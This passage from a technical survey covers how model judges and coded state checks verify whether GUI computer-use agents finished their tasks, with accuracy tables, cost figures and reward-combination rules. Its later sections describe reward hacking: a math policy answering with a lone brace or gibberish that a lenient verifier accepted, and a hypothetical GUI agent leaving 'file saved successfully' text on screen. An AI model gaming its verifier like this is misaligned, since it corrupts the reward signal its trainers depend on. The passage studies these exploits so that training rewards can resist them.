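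IRA first looked for VLC's settings in the home directory of a user who didn't exist on the machine. With its second query it found the right directory, and with its third it opened a configuration file there, but the file contained nothing about the minimal interface. IRA then tried to restart VLC to see what would happen, but its three clicks to close the window all missed. Finally, it searched a different configuration file, `vlcrc`, and found the line `qt-minimal-view=1`, which makes VLC start in the minimal interface.

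A check that used the path from IRA's first query would have marked this run, and every other correct run of the task, as a failure. IRA recovered because it looked elsewhere when it found the directory missing. But the attempt to restart VLC shows a new risk, because a judge that operates the device can change the state it is supposed to judge.

Sometimes a query has to show that something is absent. In another run, the user wanted Chrome to stop opening `funbrain.com` at launch. IRA checked Chrome's preferences, system-wide policies, desktop launchers and installed extensions, then searched the relevant folders for the site's name. It gave a score of 1 only after none of these checks found the site. The passive judge had given 0.10 because the Chrome settings page looked the same before and after the run.

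### Accuracy on GUI-RewardBench

Shi and colleagues tested passive judges on GUI-RewardBench, a benchmark of 321 desktop runs by two GUI agents on tasks in ten application categories. To build it, they replayed 327 candidate runs three times each and removed six whose final state wasn't stable. Most of the remaining runs can't be judged from the screen alone.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
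|---|---|---|---|
| DistRL's judge, the best passive one | 78.8% | 92.6% | 65.5% |
| IRA with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.0% | 88.7% | 79.6% |
| IRA with GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 94.0% | 76.2% |
| IRA with GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 93.7% | 77.6% |

With GPT-5.5, IRA had higher recall than the passive judge and almost the same precision. The passive judges on this benchmark tended to reject a run when they couldn't see the result, so access to files and settings mostly prevented correct runs from being rejected. On OSWorld-Verified, the passive judges accepted a larger share of the failed runs, and VAGEN improved both precision and recall. Whether inspection improves precision, recall, or both thus depends on the mistakes the passive judge makes.

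The gain doesn't come from a better model, because Shi and colleagues compared IRA with the same models given only the first and last screenshots. Those models were between 76.3% and 78.8% accurate. IRA added 8.4 points with GPT-5.5, 9.1 with GPT-5.4 and 6.2 with the open-weights Qwen3.6.

The scripts that supply the reference labels run after each judge has finished with the device. Because the device's state can change during replay or inspection, the scripts counted 171 successes after the passive judges and 152 after IRA with GPT-5.5. The recall figures therefore aren't based on exactly the same set of successes. The scripts may also be too strict, as they were on OSWorld-Verified.

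Shi and colleagues made a separate comparison with people. They generated 855 new tasks from the starting states of their existing ones, had an agent attempt 100 of them, and compared IRA's verdicts with human labels:

| | IRA: success | IRA: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: success | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| People: failure | 0 | 71 | 71 |

Agreement was 94%, and Cohen's κ was 0.84. Rejecting every run would have given 71% agreement and a κ of 0. IRA passed none of the 71 failures, so its false positive rate on such runs is 5% or less, with 95% confidence. Recall was 23 out of 29, or 79%, about the same as on GUI-RewardBench. With so few successes, the true recall could be from about 60% to 92%.

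Five of the six disagreements were in LibreOffice tasks, where κ was only 0.62. All 15 Chrome runs were failures, so the 100% agreement there gives no information about recall.

### When the judge finds nothing

Letting a judge operate the device doesn't always make it better. Shi and colleagues tested a version that had only GUI tools and no instructions to list and verify conditions. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, precision and recall both rose compared with judging from screenshots. With Qwen3.6, precision rose but recall dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to poor navigation, which keeps the model from finding the evidence and leads it to conclude that the agent failed the task.

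ProRe shows the same pattern. Dai and colleagues added its components one by one and recorded both kinds of error as a share of all runs:

| Version of ProRe | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| No probing | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Probing with a generic question | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Probing tasks written by the reasoner | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Comparison of claims added | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Repeated probing added | 2.6% | 2.6% |

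Probing alone removed most of the false positives but more than doubled the false negatives. The false negatives fell once the reasoner compared claims from the original run with those from the probe, presumably because a failed search no longer outweighed good evidence in the recording.

The full version of IRA restored Qwen3.6's recall. It adds explicit conditions as well as system and application tools to the GUI-only version, but Shi and colleagues didn't test the two additions separately. The tool counts suggest that the conditions were important. Half of Qwen3.6's tool calls in the full version were still GUI actions, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5, so it can't have improved just by avoiding the interface.

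A builder can also let the judge abstain when the evidence is inconclusive. In Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA, each requirement is marked as met, unmet or unknown. Marking it as met requires direct evidence, such as a file read or a screenshot taken after the relevant action, and the agent's claim to have finished isn't enough. Marking it as unmet requires two separate probes that point to failure, so one unsuccessful search can't cause a correct run to fail. If a mandatory requirement remains unknown and none is unmet, the judge abstains.

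Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a passive judge and with a check that a model generated for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' scripts provided the labels.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Failed runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Passive judge | 78.4% | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated check | 82.4% | 84.8% | 16.9% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 87.9% | 7.7% |
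| OSWorld | Passive judge | 73.4% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| OSWorld | Generated check | 75.9% | 78.1% | 25.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 71.3% | 13.9% |

VeriCUA wrongly passed about half as many failed runs as the generated checks did. OpenComputer's repaired checks agreed with human judgments on 94.2% of runs, though on different tasks, so VeriCUA's result doesn't show that inspection beats every state check.

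The table counts abstentions as failures, which explains VeriCUA's low recall on OSWorld. VeriCUA reached a decision on 78% of the OSWorld runs, and 88.7% of those decisions were correct. These figures imply that about half of the undecided runs had succeeded. Giving undecided runs a reward of 0 during training would penalize many correct runs, so it would be better to leave them out of the group. However, the policy will learn little from tasks where abstentions are common.

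A separate paper with the same name, *VeriCUA* (2026), trains a judge to probe the device instead of relying on instructions and rules.

### What an inspection costs

Inspection uses many more tokens than passive judging, and the amount varies widely from run to run. Shi and colleagues measured both for the same underlying models:

| Model | Passive judge, tokens per run | IRA, median | IRA, mean |
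|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,050 | 14,900 | 59,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,110 | 23,800 | 120,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2,980 | 25,900 | about 139,100 |

With GPT-5.5, a typical inspection uses about five times as many tokens as a passive verdict, but a few very long inspections raise the mean to about twenty times as many. Total token use in training depends on the mean, so at the scale of CUA-Gym's training, with about two million scored runs, a passive judge would use around 6 billion tokens and IRA around 120 billion.

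An IRA inspection takes 3.3 steps on average with GPT-5.5 and 8.2 with Qwen3.6. The number of steps is a poor guide to cost, because an open-weight model may still be cheaper to run if its lower price per token makes up for the extra tokens.

Dai and colleagues put the cost of ProRe at $0.063 per run, compared with $0.010 to $0.017 for passive judges. They argue that better verdicts can offset this because the attempts themselves are expensive. They estimate the cost of collecting 1,000 successes that the judge recognizes, using a policy that succeeds 60% of the time. ProRe needs about 1,780 attempts and the best passive judge about 1,885. Including the attempts, the total cost is about the same, at $1,749 for ProRe and $1,767 for the passive judge.

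This estimate doesn't count the failed runs that each judge rewards. If errors are equally likely on successes and failures, as Dai and colleagues' calculation assumes, the passive judge would pass about 87 failures along with its 1,000 successes, and ProRe would pass about 45. For GRPO, roughly halving the wrong rewards at the same total cost is a better argument for inspection than the saving in attempts.

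Inspection also delays the next run, because the emulator or virtual machine must stay in its final state until the judge finishes. A passive judge can instead score the recording later, on another machine. Saving a snapshot frees the device, but Cui and colleagues note that restoring virtual machine snapshots is slow and takes a lot of storage. Replaying the recorded actions on another machine is an alternative, although it may not produce the same final state.

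The judge can avoid some of this work when the policy attempts the same task many times. VeriCUA's judge can build a small checker from the reads it found useful, and Sun and colleagues note that later runs of the task can reuse it if the application stores its data in the same way. With 16 runs per task, the judge could explore the device once and apply the checker to the other 15 runs. The checker would need the same kind of audit as any other generated check.

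## Training the judge to choose its checks and when to stop

The inspecting judges in the previous section are general-purpose models that are prompted, but not trained, to decide what to check and when to stop. In October 2026, Zhizhou Wang, Yaxi Lu and colleagues trained a judge, VeriCUA, to make these decisions. From here on, "VeriCUA" means this trained judge, not the prompted system of the same name by Sun and colleagues.

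### Larger models and the choice of checks

Zhizhou Wang and colleagues first ran prompted models of different sizes in the same inspection loop and compared their verdicts with state checks on OSWorld for desktops, MobileWorld for phones and WebArena-Verified for websites. Average agreement was 69.6% for both Qwen3-VL-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and the much larger Kimi-K2.6, and 68.1% for GPT-5.4. Adding two example lists of conditions to the prompt changed the two larger models' results by at most about one percentage point.

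Their explanation is that a check's value becomes clear only when it is run. The instruction and screenshots suggest which checks sound reasonable, but they don't show where the application keeps the evidence, what state the agent left behind or what the judge can reach. In one case, the judge had to confirm that Presenter Console, a LibreOffice Impress feature, was off. It searched for nine steps without a result when the check specified only this condition, but got an answer in two steps when the check also included where to look, under Tools and then Options.

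Although the average is flat, results differ widely by platform. GPT-5.4 beat the 4B model by 8 points on desktops and lost to it by 9.5 on phones. The average also gives each benchmark equal weight, although OSWorld supplies 414 of the runs and the other two supply 100 each. Weighted by runs, the three models' scores rise slightly, from 71.7% to 72.8% to 75.2%. Sun and colleagues also gained 2.7 points on a set of hard recorded runs when they switched their prompted judge from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A larger model can therefore help, but it doesn't reliably choose better checks on every platform.

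### The loop between judge and probe

VeriCUA divides the work between two models. The judge receives the task, the list of the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five completion conditions and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. In the paper's notation, call $k$ to the judge $J_\phi$ gives

$$\left(v^{(k)}, C^{(k)}\right) = J_\phi\left(x, \mathcal{H}^{(k)}\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K,$$

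where $x$ is the task, $\mathcal{H}^{(k)}$ the evidence so far, $C^{(k)}$ the conditions with their statuses and $v^{(k)}$ the verdict. The verdict is success if every condition is satisfied, failure if any is violated and uncertain otherwise.

If the verdict is uncertain, the unresolved conditions go to the probe, a second model that operates the device through its graphical interface for up to 15 steps. The probe returns updated statuses and supporting screenshots, and the judge decides again. The probe can run at most twice ($K = 2$).

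Zhizhou Wang and colleagues train only the judge. They keep the probe fixed so that they can credit better verdicts to the judge's choices, and so that a builder can replace the probe without retraining. Agreement on OSWorld was 82.0% with a 35B probe, 82.7% with a 9B one and 82.1% with a 4B one. The probe's misreadings can still affect the verdict, because the judge is prompted to keep the probe's statuses unless a screenshot clearly contradicts them.

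The main example is a task that requires speaker notes on every slide. A prompted GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching a result. The trained judge instructed the probe to look for a slide with missing notes. The probe found one, which violated a condition, and the judge stopped with a verdict of failure.

This shortcut works because a single missing note is enough to prove failure. If the agent had added all the notes, the probe would have to check the whole presentation, and with at most 30 steps, it might not finish a long one.

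Training also changed how the probe used its steps. In 33 OSWorld cases where the recording lacked the decisive evidence, 61.9% of probe actions under the trained judge went towards relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% under GPT-5.4. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% to 5.5%. Dead ends fell only from 25.4% to 21.7%, so finding the right place remained difficult.

### One attempt per final state

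GRPO could in principle train a judge as it trains an agent, by comparing several attempts from the same starting point. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2026) does this for a model that verifies solutions to mathematics problems. The verifier judges each solution several times, and each attempt earns +1 if its verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. The attempts can share a starting point because reading a written solution doesn't change it.

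A device in its final state is harder to share between verification attempts. An agent's run starts from a saved state that a program can restore, but a judge starts wherever that run ended. Replaying the same actions may lead to a different state, and two devices with identical screenshots may differ in an unsaved edit. Inspecting the device also changes it, if only by opening menus. Zhizhou Wang and colleagues therefore allow one verification attempt per final state during training.

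This is only a practical limit. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues snapshot the emulator when the agent stops and run several verification passes from that state. A builder with fast snapshots could use them to train a judge with GRPO. Restoring virtual machines is slow on desktops, so a method that needs only one attempt is much more convenient there.

Zhizhou Wang and colleagues also use replay when they test the judges. They re-execute each recorded run six times and keep it only if the state check gives the same result every time and the last screenshots look almost the same. They then give each trial of an inspecting judge its own re-executed copy of the run. Their accuracy figures therefore cover only runs with reproducible outcomes, but a judge that supplies training rewards also has to score runs that this filter would remove.

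### Comparing attempts across the batch

Without a group to compare with, the training method needs another reference point. VeriCUA uses REINFORCE++, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, designed to work even with a single attempt per prompt. It compares each attempt with all the others in the batch:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\mathcal{B}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\mathcal{B}}^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

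Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\mu_{\mathcal{B}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal{B}}^2$ are the mean and variance of the rewards in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Everything the judge wrote during the attempt gets the same $A_i$, so the conditions it listed share the credit for the final verdict. The probe's output gets no credit.

A reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one would not teach the judge when to stop. With several attempts at the same case, one might reach the same verdict without probing, which would show that the probe was unnecessary. A single attempt allows no such comparison, so the reward itself has to favour stopping early. The table gives the exact reward for each outcome. The last column shows the advantages in an invented batch of 100 attempts, in which the five outcomes occur 60, 20, 12, 6 and 2 times, in table order.

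| Outcome | Did the judge use the probe? | Reward | Advantage in the example batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | No | +1.0 | +0.60 |
| Correct verdict | Yes | +0.7 | +0.13 |
| Wrong verdict | No | −0.7 | −2.08 |
| Wrong verdict | Yes | −0.3 | −1.45 |
| Unresolved or invalid | Either | −1.0 | −2.56 |

The schedule implies a rule for when probing pays. Suppose the judge would be right with probability $a$ from the screenshots alone and with probability $b$ after probing. If every attempt ends in a verdict, the expected rewards are

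$$\text{stop: } a - 0.7(1-a) = 1.7a - 0.7, \qquad \text{probe: } 0.7b - 0.3(1-b) = b - 0.3.$$

Probing has the higher expected reward when $b > 1.7a - 0.4$. If probing would make the judge 90% reliable, the judge should probe whenever its chance of being right from the screenshots alone is below about 76%. As a side effect, when $a$ is below 57%, probing has the higher expected reward even if it adds no information, because a wrong verdict is penalized less after a probe.

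The schedule also discourages abstaining. An uncertain final verdict earns −1.0, less than any wrong one, so the judge scores higher by guessing. Sun and colleagues' system instead abstains on doubtful runs. A builder who wants to exclude such runs from the agent's training would have to change the −1.0 reward.

The judge also gets −1.0 when the state check returns no result. This penalizes the judge for a fault in the labelling code, and dropping those attempts would be simpler.

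Comparing attempts across a batch mixes final states of different difficulty. In the example, a judge that finds a hidden setting after a long search gets +0.13, while one that notices an obvious error on the last screenshot gets +0.60. Subtracting the same average from both doesn't change which decision earns more reward in a given state, so over many states the judge should still learn to probe where it helps. But the signal is noisier than it would be if attempts were compared within one state. The *REINFORCE++* paper recommends subtracting a group average first for tasks with many tool calls, but that requires several attempts per state.

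A wrong label does less harm in a large batch, where it gives its own attempt the wrong advantage but barely changes the other attempts' advantages, than in a small GRPO group, where the entire training signal can come from that label.

### State checks as the judge's training labels

The labels come from OSWorld's coded state checks. For each training run, the check scores the final state before the probe interacts with it, and the judge's reward depends on whether its verdict matches that score. The trained judge works without the check, so state checks written for some tasks can be used to train a judge that scores tasks that don't have one.

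VeriCUA uses the labels in two stages:

1. Kimi-K2.6, acting as the judge, inspects OSWorld runs. Zhizhou Wang and colleagues keep about 1,270 records of its work whose final verdicts matched the state check, and fine-tune the smaller judge on them. This also teaches the judge the required output format.
2. Four different agents attempt 280 OSWorld tasks. The judge inspects each final state once and learns from the reward schedule.

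The first stage, imitation, raised the 4B judge's agreement on OSWorld from 73.7% to 79.4%, about two thirds of the total gain. After this stage, the judge scored higher than its teacher, Kimi-K2.6 (75.9%), probably because the state checks had removed the teacher's mistakes from the examples. The second stage raised agreement to 82.0%. This gain of 2.6 points, or about 11 of the 414 runs, came mainly from runs where the judge used the probe.

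A judge trained on scripts like those Cui and colleagues audited loses reward when it approves correct runs that the scripts reject. If a script consistently rejects an unusual but valid route, the judge may learn to reject similar routes elsewhere. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best model judges disagreed with benchmarks' own checks on about a quarter of desktop verdicts. The judges were presumably wrong in some of those cases. But in *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people re-examined 71 disagreements between a model judge and the rules without knowing which verdict was whose, and they sided with the judge more often than with the rules. The checks need an audit before they are used as labels, because the new tasks will have no checks to contradict the judge.

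Both of these projects trained judges without state checks. SeekJudge reads only the recording. It turns the run into a text timeline, then picks one screenshot at a time and asks a focused question about it, for up to eight rounds. Wan and colleagues tuned the prompts partly on about 20 human-labelled runs. They then had larger models judge runs on 10,905 tasks and fine-tuned a 9B model on the records. On 278 deliberately hard tasks, the fine-tuned model reached an F1 score of 74.2 against human verdicts, compared with 71.3 for an untrained 8B model in the same framework.

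Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained their OS-Shepherd judges on nearly 100,000 judgments without new human labels. Part of that training targets runs where the agent failed but reported success.

Approaches like these apply to any task with a recording, but a teacher given only the recording can't reliably label runs when the decisive evidence doesn't appear in it. A state check can label those runs reliably, and VeriCUA's judge can then learn when it needs to inspect the device.

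### Agreement on desktops, phones and websites

Zhizhou Wang and colleagues trained the judge only on OSWorld and then froze it. Each figure in the table is the average agreement with state checks over four trials, and the last column weights the three benchmarks equally.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA, 4B | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
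| Same 4B model, untrained | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| VeriCUA, 1B | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |
| Same 1B model, untrained | 52.29% | 58.75% | 40.50% | 50.51% |
| GPT-5.4 with examples | 81.40% | 66.25% | 58.50% | 68.72% |

The 4B judge beats GPT-5.4 with examples by 5.36 points on average, but almost none of that lead comes from desktops. On OSWorld, GPT-5.4 without examples scored 81.88%, 0.12 points from the 4B judge's score, or half a run out of 414. Weighted by runs, the 4B judge's lead over GPT-5.4 with examples is about 2.9 points. It is still useful that a model small enough to run locally can match GPT-5.4 in this loop.

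The OSWorld figure may also be somewhat optimistic. The test runs are separate from the training runs, but some tasks may appear in both, and the judge could have learned in training where to find the evidence for those tasks.

The other two benchmarks test transfer better. On phones, training added 4 percentage points to the 4B judge's score, and the trained judge beat every other method tested. On websites, training added 1.25 points. The 1B model gained far more on both, though some of that gain probably came from learning to produce well-formed verdicts.

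On the web benchmark, the 1B, 2B and 4B versions of the trained judge all reached between 62.0% and 62.75% agreement, which suggests that something other than the judge's size limits agreement. The cause could be the probe, the benchmark's labels or the tasks. Some tasks require answering a question, such as how many reviews a shop received in a given month, and the probe has to repeat the search to check the answer. Whatever the cause, more than one verdict in three is wrong, which is too many for a training reward. The comparison reports only agreement, so it doesn't show how many of the errors are failed runs that would earn a reward.

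Probing made a large difference on OSWorld, where the judge had trained. The 4B judge agreed with OSWorld's checks 74.1% of the time with no probe rounds and 82.0% with two, and most of the gain came from the first round. Probing helped partly because it let the judge reach a definite verdict, since an uncertain verdict counts as wrong.

The trained judge also used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with examples, depending on the benchmark. This count excludes the judge's own tokens, which are hard to compare across models. Including them would probably increase VeriCUA's advantage, because its judge is so small. The design also shortens the judge's context, since the judge sees the findings but not the full record of the probe's search.

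### Why IRA's 86.9% is not a higher score on the same test

Shi and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy for IRA, the prompted inspecting judge from the previous section, and it is tempting to rank that above VeriCUA's 82.0% on OSWorld or its 74.1% average. The two tests differ in nearly everything that affects the result:

| | IRA | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-VL-4B, trained |
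| Access to the device | Shell, files, application tools and interface | Interface only |
| Runs | 321 desktop runs by two agents | 414 desktop, 100 phone and 100 web runs by five agents |
| Screening by replay | Three replays, relatively stable final state | Six replays, identical outcome and similar screenshots |
| When the script labels the run | After the judge has acted | Before the probe acts |

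Such differences matter enough that the ranking of the three passive judges both teams tested reversed between the two evaluations. On IRA's benchmark, the judges from DistRL, DigiRL and ZeroGUI scored 78.8%, 78.5% and 67.6%. On VeriCUA's OSWorld runs, where all three used the same 4B model, they scored 61.8%, 63.7% and 71.5%. Cui and colleagues' VAGEN agreed with scripts on 83.1% of runs when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on only 65.3% of a different set when Zhizhou Wang and colleagues ran it with the 4B model.

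A fair comparison would give IRA and VeriCUA the same final states and record the script's verdict before either interacts with the device. It would also help to run IRA on the 4B model and to let VeriCUA's probe use the shell, since a judge that can read a configuration file has less need to learn which menu to open.

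## Combining a check and a judgment on the same run

When a task has both a state check and a model judge, a builder can run both on the same final state and combine their results into one reward. How the results are combined can matter more than the accuracy of either verifier. In the example below, adding a judge to a good check lowers precision from 96% to 78%.

Let $c$ be the check's verdict and $j$ the judge's, each 0 or 1. For a reward that averages over $N$ completion conditions, let $y_i$ be 1 if condition $i$ holds and 0 otherwise.

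| Rule | Reward | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | $c \cdot j$ | The check is a gate, and the judge's verdict counts only if the check passes |
| Either may pass | $\max(c, j)$ | The judge can rescue a run that the check rejects |
| Weighted sum | $w\,c + (1-w)\,j$ | A run that convinces only one verifier earns part of the reward |
| Average over conditions | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$ | Code or a judge decides each condition, and the reward is the share that hold |

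Assigning each task to a single verifier avoids the question of merging, but then neither verifier can catch the other's mistakes.

### A thousand runs under each rule

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 runs, of which 200 succeed, and DistRL's passive judge evaluates them. It accepts 65.5% of successful runs and 6% of failed ones, the rates Shi and colleagues measured on their benchmark.

On its own, this judge rewards 131 successes and 48 failures, so its precision is 73%. That is well below the 92.6% it reached on the benchmark, because here there are four failures for every success.

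A loose check can then serve as a gate. For the export task, it might confirm only that `res.png` exists on the desktop and is a valid image. If it rejects 80% of the failures the judge would have rewarded and 2% of the successes, about 10 false rewards and 128 true ones remain, which raises precision to 93%.

Suppose a strict check of the whole result accepts 90% of successes and 1% of failures. Given 200 successes and 800 failures, the check alone rewards 180 successes and 8 failures, for a precision of 96%. If the judge can accept runs that the check rejects, it evaluates the remaining 20 successes and 792 failures. It accepts 13 of those successes and 48 of those failures. The combined reward then goes to 193 successes and 56 failures, and precision falls to 78%.

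The error rates of both checks are invented, and the arithmetic assumes that the check and the judge make their mistakes independently. If $r$ is the share of successes a verifier accepts and $f$ the share of failures it accepts, then under that assumption

$$r_{\text{gate}} = r_c\, r_j, \qquad f_{\text{gate}} = f_c\, f_j,$$

$$r_{\text{rescue}} = 1-(1-r_c)(1-r_j), \qquad f_{\text{rescue}} = 1-(1-f_c)(1-f_j).$$

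A gate multiplies two small false positive rates, while the rescue rule roughly adds them. When most runs fail, the addition is expensive.

A builder with both checks can also combine the rules. The loose check rejects the runs that fail it, the strict check accepts the runs that pass it, and the judge decides the rest. If every run that passes the strict check also passes the loose one, 16 successes and 152 failures reach the judge.

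| Rule | Successes rewarded, of 200 | Failures rewarded, of 800 | Precision | Runs the judge must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 131 | 48 | 73% | 1,000 |
| Loose check as gate, then judge | 128 | 10 | 93% | 356 |
| Strict check alone | 180 | 8 | 96% | 0 |
| Strict check, judge may rescue | 193 | 56 | 78% | 812 |
| Loose gate, strict check, judge in between | 190 | 17 | 92% | 168 |

The last column matters when the judge inspects the device, because each verdict then uses tens of thousands of tokens on average. With a gate, the judge can skip every run that the code has already rejected.

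The gate can only remove rewards, and it removes some from successful runs, so recall stays below the judge's own 65.5%. It also leaves more GRPO groups without a rewarded run to learn from. If every task had a 20% success rate, 17% of groups of eight would contain no success, and about 30% would contain no rewarded run with the loose gate and the judge. If that is too many, improving the judge's recall is a better first step than loosening the gate.

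In this example, the rescue rule falls short of 95% precision even with a better judge. With GPT-5.5, Shi and colleagues' inspecting judge accepted 77.6% of successes and about 4.7% of failures. Using it to rescue runs that the strict check rejected would give a precision of 81%. To keep precision at 95%, a judge would have to accept no more than about 0.3% of the failures it reads, or roughly 2 in 792.

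### When the mistakes overlap

The gate in the example removes 80% of the judge's false positives because the two verifiers err independently. If the failures that fool the judge also tend to fool the check, the gate helps less:

| Share of the judge's false positives that the gate also passes | Failures rewarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 10 | 93% |
| 50% | 24 | 84% |
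| 100% | 48 | 73% |

The two verifiers' errors are likely to overlap when both misread the task in the same way or work from the same incomplete list of conditions. In the export task, if the agent exports the wrong slide, the loose check still finds a valid image, and a judge that has only screenshots of the main window may also miss the mistake.

Dependence between the check's errors and the judge's can also help. A passive judge is most likely to miss failures that don't show on the screen, such as a file saved to the wrong folder, and code catches those most easily. A gate aimed at them could remove more than 80% of the judge's false positives even if it passes 20% of all failures.

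Favourable dependence has a limited effect on the rescue rule, which rewards every run that the judge accepts, including 48 failures. Even if the two verifiers together accepted all 200 successes and the check added no false positives, precision would be 200 out of 248, or 81%. With unfavourable dependence, the judge rejects the same 20 successes as the check, and the rescue adds only false rewards.

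The separate error rates of the check and the judge don't determine the error rate of the merged reward. To calculate it, a builder needs both verdicts on the same labelled runs, counted separately for successful and failed runs.

### Why the rescue rule worked in mathematics

The rescue rule has worked well in another field. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied rewards for training language models on mathematics problems with known answers. The usual verifier uses hand-written rules to compare the model's final answer with the reference. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the reference is π/4.

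Huang and colleagues had a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters review only the answers that the rules had rejected. Averaged over four data sets, recall rose from about 93% to 96%, and precision fell from 99.5% to 98%. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest data set, precision fell from 98.8% to 95.4% and recall rose 2.6 points. A policy trained with the combined reward averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for one trained with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

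The language model's precision and recall on the rejected answers imply that it accepted about 4% or 5% of the wrong ones, only slightly less than the 6% for DistRL's judge. The policies' success rates differed more. Huang and colleagues' figures imply that between 54% and 87% of the answers were correct, depending on the data set, so there were fewer wrong answers to accept by mistake. The next table applies the strict check and the DistRL judge from the example to policies with different success rates.

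| Policy's success rate | Precision, strict check alone | Precision, judge may rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 42% |
| 20% | 96% | 78% |
| 50% | 99% | 93% |
| 70% | 99.5% | 97% |

At a 70% success rate, the rescue rule lowers precision by less than three points, much as it did in mathematics. At a 5% success rate, more than half of the rewards go to failed runs. Rescue is therefore least suitable early in GUI training and on the hardest tasks, where policies fail most often. It may become worthwhile for a task once the policy usually completes it.

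The judge's job also differs from that in mathematics, where the model only compares two short expressions, one of which is known to be correct. A GUI check may reject a run because of a hidden fault that a passive judge can't detect, in which case the judge's approval is no evidence against the rejection.

The policy can also learn to exploit a verifier that rescues rejected answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small verifier, which raised its precision on rejected answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But training with it gave worse results than training with the original. After about 450 iterations, the policy was answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them. The best score was 55.6, compared with 55.0 for rules alone. On Skywork-OR1, the policy ended up at 55.5, compared with 58.7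 for rules alone.

The rules would have rejected an opening brace, but under the rescue rule, an answer that the rules reject still goes to the model. The trick would have earned nothing if the answer had to pass both. A GUI policy could find similar tricks, such as leaving open a document that contains the words "file saved successfully". A gate that checks for the file would block this, while the rescue rule would leave the decision to the judge.

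Huang and colleagues also found that a discriminative verifier, which returns its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, held up better. When they used one for the rescue, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given, and the policy showed no sign of exploiting it. They recommend using rules alone where the rules' precision and recall are both high, and adding a model where recall is low. For GUI tasks, this choice should also depend on the policy's success rate.

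### What a weighted sum changes

A weighted sum of two pass-or-fail verdicts, with weight $w$ on the check and $1-w$ on the judge, has only four possible values: 0, $1-w$, $w$ and 1. If a threshold then turns the sum into success or failure, a simple rule without weights would give the same result. With $w = 0.7$, a threshold of 0.8 requires both verdicts to be passes, a threshold of 0.5 requires only the check to pass, and a threshold of 0.2 requires at least one of them to pass.

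If the reward is the sum itself, with no threshold, a run that passes only the judge earns 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. The low weight doesn't necessarily limit the effect of an unreliable judge. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so the effect of the weight depends on the other runs.

| Group of eight runs | Advantage of the run that convinced only the judge | Advantage of the run that convinced both |
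|---|---|---|
| One run scores 1, one scores 0.3, six score 0 | +0.41 | +2.53 |
| One run scores 0.3, seven score 0 | +2.65 | none in the group |

The weights work as the builder intended when at least one run in the group passes both the state check and the judge. If none does, the run that wrongly passes the judge gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had received the full reward. Reducing the judge's weight from 0.3 to 0.05 wouldn't change that. Most groups on hard tasks contain no real success, so only a gate limits what the judge can reward on those tasks.

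### Three published formulas

*Gating with code.* Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, describe a reward for ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in the business software Odoo. A typical task asks the agent to fill several customer orders from stock, suppliers or the factory, at the lowest cost and within a list of rules. The score has three parts: 25 points for meeting the task's constraints, 60 for how close the plan comes to the best possible one, and 15 for linking each new record to the order it serves. It can be written as

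$$R = 25\,C + G\,(60\,O + 15\,T),$$

where $C$, $O$ and $T$ are the scores for constraints, optimality and traceability, each between 0 and 1. The gate $G$ is 1 if every explicit constraint holds and 0 otherwise. A run that breaks one rule can therefore keep only part of the 25 points, however cheap its plan is. In a plain weighted sum, an agent could break a rule about suppliers, save money by doing so, and still score close to 100. A small set of structural violations also reduces the whole score to zero.

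Code computes every term of the reward. During task generation, a constraint solver finds the best possible plan, and the verifier later compares the final records in Odoo with that plan. A language model is used only during construction, to check the task files for contradictions. Agents met all the constraints in 25.9% of trials. In the rest, the gate removed the other 75 points.

Rana and Ivanov use the ERP-Bench score to compare agents, but its structure would also suit a training reward that includes a judge. For a presentation, code could test that the file exists and contains the required slides and text, and a judge could score the layout. Multiplying the judge's score by the result of the code check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, would give a presentation with the wrong figures no credit for its layout.

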